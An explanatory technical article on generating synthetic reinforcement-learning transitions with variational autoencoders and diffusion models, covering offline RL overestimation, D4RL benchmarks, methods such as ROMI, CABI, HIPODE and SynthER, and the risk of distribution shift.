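# Synthetic transitions for reinforcement learning: generation with variational autoencoders and diffusion models, and the risk of distribution shift

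## Transitions, replay and learning from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It learns from transitions, which are records of the state the agent was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state that came next. Synthetic transitions have the same form but come from a generative model instead of the environment. The model is usually a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model, two kinds of neural network that produce new examples resembling their training data. It learns the statistical pattern of real transitions and then samples new ones, which researchers add to the real data or use in its place when real experience is scarce. This creates a risk of distribution shift, because the samples may differ from what the real environment would produce or from what the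 finished agent will meet. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot go back to the environment to check.

### The decision process and its records

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and r(s, a) is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and velocities, and the action a list of motor torques.

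A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

One step of experience gives one transition, (s, a, r, s'). In many tasks an episode can end early, for instance when a robot falls, so *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) includes a termination flag d, which equals 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. A robot still on its feet when the simulation reaches its time limit would have earned more reward if it had continued. If a dataset marks this cutoff as a termination, the agent wrongly learns that no reward would have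 followed. For this reason *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a software library for sharing such datasets, keeps termination and time-limit truncation in separate fields. A generator that outputs the termination flag must also set it correctly.

Agents commonly store their transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so that each transition can be used in many updates. This works only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, including an earlier version of the agent's own policy.

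### The Bellman update

Most of these algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The Bellman update improves the estimate one transition at a time. In the form that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give for Q-learning, with the termination flag added, it reads:

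Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ (1 − d) max Q(s', a') ]

The maximum runs over all actions a' available in s'. The expression in square brackets is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it.

Suppose Q(s, a) is 5, and the agent takes a, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s', where it can go left or right. The estimates there are 6 for left and 8 for right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the new value of Q(s, a) is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 5.32. If the episode had ended at s', the target would have been the reward alone, and the new value would have been 4.6.

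The environment supplied only the reward of 1 and the next state s'. The other 7.2 points of the target came from the agent's own estimate of the value of s'. Using an estimate in the target this way is called bootstrapping, and it passes both information about distant rewards and errors in the estimates backwards through the data.

In tasks with many or continuous states, a neural network replaces the table of values, and each update moves the network's output towards the target. If actions are continuous, the algorithm can't search over every a', so a second network, the actor, learns to output an action with a high value. The value network is then called the critic. The maximization over actions still happens, but as part of training the actor.

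### Why offline learning overestimates

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot interact with the environment during training. It must learn the best target policy it can from a fixed dataset collected by a behavior policy, which is often unknown. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where this may be the only acceptable approach, because records of past patients exist but no clinic would let a half-trained policy treat new ones. Dialogue systems raise a milder version of the problem, since every trial takes up a person's time.

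To do better than the behavior policy, the target policy has to choose different actions, but the Bellman update can overestimate the value of actions missing from the dataset. If the dataset in the example contains only left turns in s', the estimate of 6 for left rests on data and is accurate. The estimate of 8 for right comes from a network that has never trained on that action, and the true value is 3. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, but the update uses 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Repeated updates pull Q(s, a) towards 8.2, states that lead to s inherit part of the excess, and the finished policy turns right and earns 3. If the network had instead estimated 1 for right, the maximum would have picked left and the target would have been correct. Maximization therefore creates a steady upward bias even if the errors average zero.

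Such an action is called out-of-distribution because the behavior policy would rarely or never take it in that state. An agent that can still act corrects the mistake when it turns right, records the poor result and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents with the same algorithm learned simultaneously from the same growing buffer for a million steps, but only one chose the actions that filled it. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

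A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard actor-critic agent on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's real returns were negative while its estimated values were very large, and adding more expert samples did not correct the overestimate. Synthetic samples that imitate the behavior policy have the same limitation, because they do not cover the actions that policy left untried.

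*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an update on recorded data may need values for out-of-distribution actions but never for out-of-distribution states, because the environment actually reached every s' in the dataset. A generator, however, can output an s' that does not exist, and the false value of that state then enters the target.

Two algorithms recur in the experiments on synthetic transitions, and they handle untried actions differently.

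TD3+BC keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) changed the actor's objective in TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, to λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the recorded action and the second term penalizes distance from it. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q, so that the balance between seeking value and imitating the data does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

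Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It fits a state value V(s) to an upper expectile of Q over the recorded actions, which is a kind of average weighted towards the better ones, and uses r + γV(s') as the target for Q. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q exceeds V.

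Both methods treat the dataset's own actions as safe ground. That assumption weakens when some of the records are synthetic.

### The D4RL datasets

Most of the evidence on synthetic transitions comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released with simulators for testing trained policies. Younis and colleagues still called it the default offline benchmark in November 2026. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each with several tiers of data. In the maze tasks, a ball (Maze2D) or a four-legged robot (AntMaze) has to reach a goal.

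| Dataset | Where the data come from | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1 million |
| medium | a partly trained policy | 1 million |
| medium-replay (or "mixed") | the whole replay buffer from training up to the medium level | 101,000 (HalfCheetah), 200,920 (Hopper), 100,930 (Walker2d) |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker data in equal parts | 2 million |
| Maze2D | a planner that steers the ball to random goals | 1 to 4 million, by maze size |
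| AntMaze | a similar planner guiding the four-legged robot, with reward only at the goal | 1 million |

The mazes test what Fu and colleagues call stitching. If one recorded path runs from A to B and another from B to C, a good learner can travel from A to C even though no recorded path covers the whole trip. Bootstrapping makes this possible by propagating the value of C back through B to A.

The D4RL score puts all tasks on one scale: 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). A random policy scores 0, an expert scores 100, and a policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100. Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. On Hopper's medium data, TD3+BC averaged 99.5 in Fujimoto and Gu's paper and 60.4 in the tests that Lu and colleagues ran on version 2 of the dataset. A gain from synthetic data therefore means little unless the baseline used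 the same dataset version and test procedure. Some tables also report the best checkpoint of a training run, as Younis and colleagues do for their regenerated datasets. Choosing that checkpoint requires access to the simulator, which a truly offline learner would not have.

### Reasons to generate transitions

The most obvious reason to generate synthetic transitions is that the dataset is small. D4RL's tasks for a simulated hand include only 25 human demonstrations each. On the regenerated version of the door-opening task, Younis and colleagues found that IQL scored 9.8 with the human data and 106.1 with data from a trained expert policy. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the gap overstates how much more data like the human demonstrations would help. Lu and colleagues provided cleaner evidence by shrinking a single dataset. Using only 3 percent of the transitions in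 Walker2d's medium-expert data, their diffusion generator, SynthER, brought agents close to their original scores.

Another reason to generate transitions is that collecting more real data can wear down a robot, put a patient at risk or take months, while sampling from a trained generator takes only computing time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, counts synthetic data as a saving only when the generated action and outcome labels remain valid.

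The third motive is coverage, because even a large dataset may have its transitions concentrated in a few regions of the state space. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of ways to scale up deep reinforcement learning, describes the aim as samples that expand coverage while preserving the environment's dynamics. These goals conflict because samples further from the recorded data add more coverage, but there is less evidence that their outcomes are right.

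### Tuple generators and dynamics models

Learned models can supply extra experience in two ways, and the difference affects which errors are possible.

A one-step dynamics model learns p(s', r | s, a), the distribution of the next state and reward given the current state and action. Levine and colleagues trace the idea to Dyna, a 1991 algorithm that combined Q-learning with one-step predictions from states the agent had already visited. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the modern offline version, which starts from a state in the dataset and, for each of k steps, lets the current policy choose an action and predicts the next state. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. It can include predictions for actions the behavior policy never took, but each prediction after the first starts from a predicted state,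 so errors can compound.

A tuple generator learns the joint distribution p(s, a, r, s'), often with the termination flag included. It takes random noise as input and outputs the whole record at once. The user draws as many records as needed and trains any offline algorithm on them, alone or mixed with the real ones. *FaST* (2026), a paper on generating transitions factor by factor, stresses that this separates dataset generation from the learner and needs no rollout of the policy. Without a rollout, errors cannot compound from one prediction to the next. But the user has less control, because a plain tuple generator cannot predict the result of a chosen action, such as turning right in s'. It produces states and actions about as often as they occur in the dataset, so its records mostly reflect the behavior policy.

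In the first step of a model rollout, the state is real and the policy has chosen the action, so only the outcome can be wrong, whereas any entry in a generated tuple can be wrong, including the starting state. The entries can also look plausible individually but be inconsistent with each other, for example when the next state is realistic but would follow from a different action than the one recorded.

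### More samples, no new observations

A generator adds samples but no new observations of the world. A model trained on 100,000 transitions can output five million, but they all derive from the original 100,000 and the assumptions built into the model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) makes the related point that learned models and replay buffers both let an agent improve by using more computation without additional data. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for a finite problem, Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values for the decision process that the batch implies. In that process, the probability of reaching s' after (s, a) is the share of the records of (s, a) that end in s'. Suppose the real data contain (s, a) four times, always followed by s', and a generator adds sixteen more records of the same pair, four of which end in a state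 that the environment never reaches from there. The learner now solves a problem in which that false outcome has a probability of 20 percent, and nothing in the combined dataset marks it as false. The generator's assumptions may still help, because real dynamics are often smooth and a model that fills the space between recorded points sensibly can keep the learner from overfitting to a few of them. But only further contact with the environment, or knowledge from outside the dataset, can confirm that the model has filled that space correctly. If the dataset contains no trace of a high-reward region, sampling more from a model of that dataset gives no reliable way to find it.

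## Generating transitions with variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each training example into a short list of numbers, the latent variable z, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the example from z. Training also pulls the latents towards a simple known distribution, so that a user can draw a random z from that distribution and decode it into a new example. With transitions, the example can be the whole tuple or one part of it, such as the action.

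### The evidence lower bound

The decoder defines p(x | z), the probability of an example x given a latent z. The latents follow a prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. The probability of x under the whole model is the average of p(x | z) over all latents, which nobody can compute exactly when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder narrows the search. For each x it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate, and these define a normal distribution q(z | x) over the latents that probably produced x. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, derive an exact split of the log probability:

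log p(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

E is the average over latents from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The last term compares the encoder's distribution with the true distribution of latents given x, which is unknown. Because this term is never negative, the other two terms sum to at most log p(x). Their sum is called the evidence lower bound, and training maximizes it instead of log p(x).

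The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the original example. If the decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, maximizing this term means minimizing the squared error between the original and its reconstruction.

The second term keeps the latents close to the prior. For a standard normal prior, the penalty for each latent coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the latent carries no information about x. The term is necessary because the decoder receives latents from the encoder during training but from the prior during generation. Many implementations multiply this term by a weight β. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger β limits how much information the latent can carry, and a smaller one preserves more detail for reconstruction.

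### One transition through training and sampling

In a simple example, a cart moves along a track. The state is the cart's position, and the action is the distance a push moves it. One recorded transition is (s, a, r, s') = (0.50, 0.20, 1.00, 0.70).

The encoder takes the four numbers and outputs μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5 for a single latent coordinate. The program draws ε from a standard normal, say −0.4, and sets z = μ + σε = 0.6. This step, called the reparameterization trick, confines the randomness to ε, so gradients can pass back through z to the encoder. The decoder turns 0.6 into (0.47, 0.23, 0.90, 0.66). The squared errors add up to 0.013 and the KL divergence is 0.638, so the total loss is about 0.65. A gradient step then adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

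Sampling does not use the encoder. The program draws z from the prior, say −1.1, and the decoder outputs (−0.31, 0.12, 0.00, −0.17). This new transition is slightly wrong, because a push of 0.12 from −0.31 leads to −0.19, not −0.17. The decoder has learned the relationship between position, push and next position only approximately.

A variational autoencoder can model the whole transition tuple jointly. This approach is simple and fast, but like any plain tuple generator, it gives the user little control over what it generates.

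### Autoencoders that propose actions

A conditional variational autoencoder generates one part of a transition given the others. Both networks receive the known part, c, as an extra input, and the bound becomes:

E[log p(x | z, c)] − KL(q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z | c))

If x is the action and c is the state, the decoder learns to imitate the behavior policy. Different latents give different actions for the same state, so the model can represent a dataset collected by different policies. Chen and colleagues describe this as a major use of autoencoders in offline reinforcement learning.

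Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, used it to build rollouts backwards. Their method, ROMI, starts from a real state s' in the dataset. A conditional autoencoder proposes an action that could have led there, and a separate reverse dynamics model predicts the preceding state s and the reward. The predicted s then serves as the s' of the next step back. Writing E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the loss for the action model is:

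(a − D(s', z))² + KL(E(s', a) ‖ N(0, I))

Every backward rollout therefore leads to a state that the environment reached. This matters in mazes, where the recorded paths never touch a wall. The learner has no evidence that walls exist, so a forward rollout can pass through one towards the goal.

Wang and colleagues combined ROMI with BCQ, an offline algorithm by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup that also uses a conditional autoencoder to keep actions near the data. On the smallest Maze2D layout with sparse rewards, BCQ scored 41.1 alone, 139.5 with backward rollouts and 8.1 with forward rollouts. Forward rollouts did better than backward ones on only three of the twelve maze tasks. To measure the contribution of ROMI's autoencoder, Wang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary cloned policy. The average score over six AntMaze tasks fell from 42.3 to 31.4, compared with 20.8 for BCQ alone. About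 half of the gain therefore depended on the autoencoder, although this estimate is rough because each task was run with three random seeds.

Generating rollouts backward does not guarantee that the earlier states are real. Lyu, Li and Lu (2022), in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, showed this in RiskWorld, a square world with a circular danger zone in the middle, where entering the zone ends the episode. They trained forward and backward models on 10,000 steps of a random policy, none of which started inside the zone. Both models generated many states in the danger zone, and the backward model also generated many outside the square.

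CABI uses a forward model and a backward model to check each other. One conditional autoencoder generates actions from s for forward steps, and another generates actions from s' for backward steps. After the forward model predicts s' from s, the backward model predicts the previous state from s', and CABI keeps the transition only if that prediction is close to the original s. It checks backward steps the same way, using the forward model. In RiskWorld, this check removed the dangerous and impossible states. Because both models were trained on the same records, they can still share errors that the check misses.

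### HIPODE: next state first, then the action

ROMI and CABI aim for reliable transitions but do not favor useful ones. Lian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *HIPODE*, first asked which kind of extra data would help if all of it were real. They added transitions from the true simulator to HalfCheetah's random dataset, on which TD3+BC scored 12.8. Data from noisy versions of the behavior policy gave at most 12.1, while data from a better policy gave 25.8. HIPODE therefore tries to generate transitions that lead to high-value states, in five steps:

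1. **Propose next states.** From a recorded state s, a conditional autoencoder decodes ten candidates for s', each from a different random latent. Its training loss is (s' − D(s, z))² + KL(E(s, s') ‖ N(0, I)).

2. **Select one by value.** A network V estimates the value of each candidate, and HIPODE keeps the highest. On recorded states, V minimizes [r + γV̄(s') − V(s)]², where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V. Lian and colleagues also add noise to each recorded state s to make a nearby state s̃, and train V on it with the loss [r + γV̄(s') − α‖s̃ − s‖ − V(s̃)]². The penalty α‖s̃ − s‖ lowers the value of states further from the data.

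3. **Infer the action.** A second conditional autoencoder generates an action that links s to the chosen s'. Its loss is (a − D(s, s', z))² + KL(E(a, s, s') ‖ N(0, I)).

4. **Infer the reward.** A third autoencoder does the same for r, with its own encoder and decoder.

5. **Check the link.** An ordinary forward dynamics model predicts where the inferred action would lead. In the TD3+BC experiments, HIPODE kept the 20 percent of transitions in each batch for which this prediction was closest to the chosen s'.

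The last step targets mismatches between the action and the next state. But HIPODE does not model the termination flag and marks every synthetic transition as non-terminal. If it generates a fall in Hopper or Walker2d, the learner adds an estimated future value even though the real environment would have ended the episode.

Lian and colleagues tested HIPODE on 15 locomotion datasets from the original version of D4RL. They used it with TD3+BC and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. The table gives total D4RL scores.

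| Synthetic data | TD3+BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| none | 971.5 | 844.9 |
| HIPODE | 1019.0 | 929.0 |
| CABI, rerun for the comparison | 979.8 | 837.5 |
| CABI, original report | 1020.7 | 887.6 |

The gains average 3.2 points per dataset for TD3+BC and 5.6 for CQL, but they are uneven. Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, where the TD3+BC score rose from 19.6 to 36.4, accounted for over a third of the total TD3+BC gain. HIPODE clearly beat CABI when Lian and colleagues reran CABI, but with TD3+BC it only matched the CABI scores that Lyu and colleagues had originally reported. Lian and colleagues also tuned the share of synthetic data for each dataset, from 5 to 70 percent of a batch with TD3+BC, which a user without a simulator could not do directly.

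In the ablations, the TD3+BC total without selection by value was 993.3, so generation alone accounted for a little under half of the gain. Repeating the best real transitions instead of generating new ones lowered the total to 886.8. Replacing the autoencoder's candidates with random points from the range of recorded states reduced the score on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data to 0.6, compared with 43.3 with no synthetic data. The value penalty alone could not reject unrealistic states, so the method depended on the autoencoder to propose candidates near the data.

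Choosing s' before a can also make the inferred action look better than it is. If the same action can lead to a good or a bad state by chance, selecting s' by value picks the good one. These robots are nearly deterministic, so tests on them would not reveal this problem.

### Predicting in a latent space of images

When states are images, an autoencoder can compress them before any prediction. An early system, described in *The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder for Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2018), combined compression and prediction in one autoencoder, which took a game image and an action and decoded the next image. In unexplored parts of a maze, the generated player could disappear, teleport or get stuck. In continuous environments, the model had difficulty with sequences longer than eight steps. In a maze of 21 by 21 tiles, PPO, an algorithm that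 optimizes the policy directly, still reached 89 percent of optimal performance on generated data, compared with 96 percent on real data. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, reached 64 percent on generated data and never converged. Andersen and colleagues suspected that the visual artifacts hurt value-based learning more because they add many false states.

Later systems use separate networks for compression and prediction. *Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imaginary Rollouts for Human-Robot Interaction* (Thabet, Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2019) built on Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models system, whose agent learned to exploit errors in its model. In the 2019 paper, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle by rotating three cubes according to a person's pointing gesture. An encoder reduced each camera image to eight numbers. A second network took these numbers and an action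 and predicted the next eight, while two more networks predicted the reward and whether the episode had ended. The agent learned from the compressed states, so the system never had to decode generated transitions into images.

The prediction network was a mixture density network, which outputs several Gaussian distributions with a probability for each. It can therefore represent distinct outcomes, such as different hand positions after the same action. Thabet and colleagues report that models that predict a single point can go completely wrong as early as the second step of a rollout.

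After 2,000 training episodes in simulation, agents that also trained on synthetic transitions solved 57.3 percent of test puzzles, compared with 42.2 percent for agents trained only on real data. After 6,000 episodes the scores were closer, at 97.0 and 92.2 percent, because the agents had by then collected enough real experience. Unlike an offline learner, these agents kept interacting with the simulator and could correct their models. The episode counts do not include the 100,000 task images that Thabet and colleagues used to train the encoder beforehand.

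When a variational autoencoder compresses an image, it can lose details that the task depends on. The reconstruction error covers every pixel, so a small object may contribute little to the loss even if it is crucial to the task. Thabet and colleagues split each image into three strips, one per cube, to help the encoder learn the relevant features.

### Averaged outcomes, loose links and ignored latents

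Suppose a robot meets an obstacle at position 0. In half of the records it passes on one side and arrives at −1, and in the other half it arrives at +1. If the latent carries no information about the side, the decoder can give only one answer, m, for both cases. Its expected squared error is

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1,

which is smallest at m = 0. The best prediction by this measure puts the robot inside the obstacle, where no record has ever placed it.

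The latent can prevent this if negative values of z decode to −1 and positive values to +1, but marking the side fully adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL term. Averaging gives a squared error of 1, so with equal weights the loss is lower when the decoder uses the latent. If the robot instead passes at −0.5 and +0.5, averaging gives a squared error of only 0.25, and the loss is lowest when the decoder ignores z and outputs 0. Raising β to 4 has the same effect on the original example.

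Even with a useful latent variable, the decoder generates some false outcomes. It is a continuous function, so as z moves from negative to positive, its output must pass through every position between −1 and +1. If the output rises linearly from −1 to +1 between z = −0.25 and z = 0.25, and the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, about 10 percent of the samples land inside the obstacle.

Averaging can do more harm when the model generates actions than when it generates next states. *FaST* describes the dynamics of D4RL's locomotion tasks as nearly deterministic, so the distribution of the next state given both s and a has a single peak, and its mean is a good prediction. The distribution of actions given only s can have several peaks. For example, a falling Hopper can recover through several combinations of joint torques, but the average of two good combinations may not work. *FaST* therefore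 uses a mixture of 15 Gaussians for actions and predicts only the mean for next states.

Posterior collapse occurs when the decoder ignores the latent. The decoder then averages over possible outputs, and generation loses the diversity that makes it useful. HIPODE's ten candidates would be nearly identical, so selecting among them with the value network would make little difference, and ROMI would propose the same action every time it started from the same state.

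Joint autoencoders have another weakness, seen in the cart example, because the usual Gaussian decoder treats the noise in each entry as independent once z is fixed. If s, a and s' each carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in s' − (s + a) has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, which is almost as large as the movement from a push of 0.1. Each entry looks accurate on its own, but together they misrepresent the action's effect. Using the decoder's mean without added noise helps, though reconstruction errors in the separate entries remain. Robot data are especially sensitive to these errors because s' is usually very close to s, so *FaST* predicts the change in state and adds it to s.

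### Current uses

According to *FaST*, diffusion models have become the most prominent generators of whole transitions. Autoencoders are less expressive, but Chen and colleagues note that they are lighter than diffusion models and train more stably than generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated data from real data. Recent work uses autoencoders where a compact latent space is itself useful.

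*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) uses about a million transitions from one simulated robot and 5,000 from a target version with different gravity, friction or body shape. It trains a single autoencoder on (s, a, s') from both. In the latent space, it matches low-reward source transitions with nearby high-reward ones and fits a simple rule for the shift between them. It then applies this rule to low-reward target transitions and decodes the results, with the reward carried alongside the latent. Because each sample starts from a real target transition, the method avoids regions of the prior that no training example occupies.

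Across eight settings, adding up to 1,000 synthetic transitions raised the total score from 359.5 for IQL to 451.3. One HalfCheetah setting accounted for 35 of the 92 points gained. Repeating high-reward target transitions reached only 384.5, so the new samples helped more than resampling did. With only 500 target transitions, however, the method did worse than the baseline. When Won and colleagues replayed generated transitions in the target simulator, the reward labels were fairly accurate, but next-state accuracy varied by task and was not consistently higher where the policy performed better.

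Other systems use a separate model to generate transitions and keep the autoencoder for another task. In *Beyond Static Datasets*, Agand and Chen (2026) generated rollouts with a recurrent network and used an autoencoder to discard state-action pairs that looked unlike the training data. Removing the autoencoder reduced performance by 61 percent, while removing two other checks reduced it by 6 and 2 percent. On random datasets, their method averaged 23.0, compared with 18.7 for ReBRAC, a more carefully tuned relative of TD3+BC. But they had trained the recurrent network and the autoencoder on a mixture of D4RL data that included expert trajectories, which a learner with only random data would not have.

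## Generating single transitions with diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic example remains. This lets it settle the rough outline before the details, whereas a variational autoencoder has to turn a random latent into a finished transition in one pass. To generate single transitions, researchers write each one as a flat vector, x = (s, a, r, s', d). For Walker2d, x has 42 entries: 17 for each state, 6 for the action, and one each for the reward and the termination flag.

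### Noising, denoising and the score

During training, the program takes a real record x and adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ to every entry. A neural network D, the denoiser, receives the noisy vector and the value of σ and tries to recover x. The loss, in the form given by Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, is the squared error:

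E‖D(x + n; σ) − x‖²

The average E is over records, noise and noise levels, which range from almost no noise to enough to hide the data completely. Karras and colleagues concentrate training on intermediate levels, because at very low levels there is hardly any noise to find, and at very high levels the right answer is always close to the dataset average.

Write y for the noisy vector. The output with the lowest expected error is E[x | y], the average of all clean records that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities. This average reveals which direction leads back towards the data. Let p(y; σ) be the density of noisy vectors at level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, known as the score, points towards higher density, and it satisfies

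∇ log p(y; σ) = (D(y; σ) − y) / σ²

This follows because the noisy density is an average of Gaussians, one centered on each clean record x. The gradient of each Gaussian with respect to y is the Gaussian itself times (x − y)/σ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by p(y; σ) gives the score. The division weights each record by its probability given y, so the score equals (E[x | y] − y)/σ². A trained denoiser therefore provides the score without computing the density.

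### From noise to a sample

Sampling follows an equation that moves a vector from one noise level to another while keeping its distribution correct:

dx = −σ'(t) σ(t) ∇ log p(x; σ(t)) dt

Here σ'(t) is the rate at which the noise level changes with t. Karras and colleagues recommend σ(t) = t, so that t is simply the noise level. Substituting the formula for the score then gives

dx/dt = (x − D(x; t)) / t

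The sampler draws pure noise at a high level and solves this equation backwards to t = 0. The simplest step, from level t down to a lower level u, is

new x = (u/t) x + (1 − u/t) D(x; t)

Each step therefore mixes the current vector with the denoiser's best guess at the clean record.

The robot that passes an obstacle at 0 and ends at −1 or +1 with equal probability shows why this avoids the averaging seen in autoencoders. For these two outcomes the ideal denoiser is D(x; t) = tanh(x/t²). A toy sampler with three steps might start at x = 1.00:

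| Noise level t | x | D(x; t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.98 | |

At the first step the denoiser's output is near 0, inside the obstacle, because the noise hides which side the robot took. But x moves only partway there. As the noise falls, the output shifts towards +1, and the sample ends close to a real outcome. A sample that started at −1.00 would end at −0.98.

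Samples that start near 0 can still end up inside the obstacle. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, about 9 percent of this toy sampler's outputs land there. Smaller steps reduce that share, and an exact solution brings it to zero. But a trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser, so some impossible outcomes can remain no matter how many steps the sampler takes.

In the example with only two records, the ideal denoiser can reproduce only those two. Similarly, a network that exactly minimized the training loss on any finite dataset would generate only copies of its training records. A real network generates new transitions because it is smooth and falls short of that minimum. What it generates between the training records depends on its architecture and training.

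### SynthER step by step

SynthER (Lu et al., 2023) applies this method to the whole transition. It rescales every continuous entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a large joint velocity does not dominate the loss. It leaves the termination flag at 0 or 1, models it as a continuous number, and rounds the generated value at 0.5. Lu et al. acknowledge that this is crude. In Walker2d's expert data, only about one record in a million marks a termination, so the network has almost no examples of what ends an episode.

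In the scheme of Karras and colleagues, the denoiser's output is a weighted sum of the noisy input and the output of a network F. The weight on the input is σ_data²/(σ² + σ_data²), where σ is the noise level and σ_data is the standard deviation of the clean data. If σ_data is 1, the weight is 0.99 at σ = 0.1, so F adds only a small correction. At σ = 80 the weight is nearly 0, and almost all of the output comes from F.

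In SynthER, F is a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, making deep networks easier to train. It has six layers of 1,024 units and about 6 million parameters. For three of the larger datasets, Lu and colleagues got better samples by widening the layers to as many as 2,048 units, for a total of about 25 million parameters. They credit both the depth and the residual connections, but their ablation on Hopper's medium-expert data supports only the depth. Going from two to six layers raised TD3+BC's score from 78.5 to 101.1, while a six-layer network without residual connections reached 100.4. Later comparisons do not always use the same version of SynthER. For example, *GTA* (2024), which generates longer pieces of trajectories, used a network of 25.6 million parameters for every environment when it ran SynthER as a baseline.

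Sampling takes 128 steps from a noise level of 80 down to 0. The sampler evaluates the denoiser twice at every step except the last to correct for the curvature of the path, so one batch of transitions needs 255 evaluations. It also adds fresh noise before most steps and then removes more than it added. With SynthER's settings, the added noise raises the level by 41 percent at each step between noise levels 0.05 and 50. Fresh noise helps correct errors from earlier steps, but Karras and colleagues found that too much gradually erases detail in images, probably because a denoiser trained on squared error removes slightly too much noise. They had to search for the right amount separately for each model. SynthER uses the values they found for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, which may not be the best values for robot data.

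On one V100 graphics processor, training the generator takes about 17 minutes and sampling 100,000 transitions takes 90 seconds. Lu and colleagues generated 5 million transitions per dataset, which takes 75 minutes at that rate. They chose this number after testing sample sizes from 50,000 to 5 million on Walker2d's medium-replay data, where performance leveled off at around 5 million.

Finally, SynthER discards the real data and trains the offline learner only on synthetic transitions. This tests the generator strictly, because no real data remain to dilute its errors. Users need not discard the real data, however. With an equal mix of real and synthetic data, the average locomotion scores were 59.2 for TD3+BC and 62.7 for IQL. Each score fell between those for purely real and purely synthetic data, within about a point of both.

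### Comparison with an autoencoder and a GAN

Lu and colleagues compared their diffusion model with two generators designed for ordinary data tables, the variational autoencoder TVAE and the generative adversarial network CTGAN, both introduced in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019). They used one dataset, HalfCheetah medium-replay, and two statistical scores on which 1 is perfect.

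The marginal score compares real and synthetic data one column at a time. For each column, it finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and synthetic values, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. *KSComplement*, from the documentation of the scoring library SDMetrics, defines the column's score as 1 minus this gap. The marginal score is the average over all columns. If 30 percent of real joint angles but 35 percent of synthetic ones lie below some value, and no other value gives a larger gap, that column scores 0.95.

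SDMetrics' *CorrelationSimilarity* gives each pair of columns a score of 1 − |S − R|/2, where R is their correlation in the real data and S is their correlation in the synthetic data. The correlation score is the average over all pairs.

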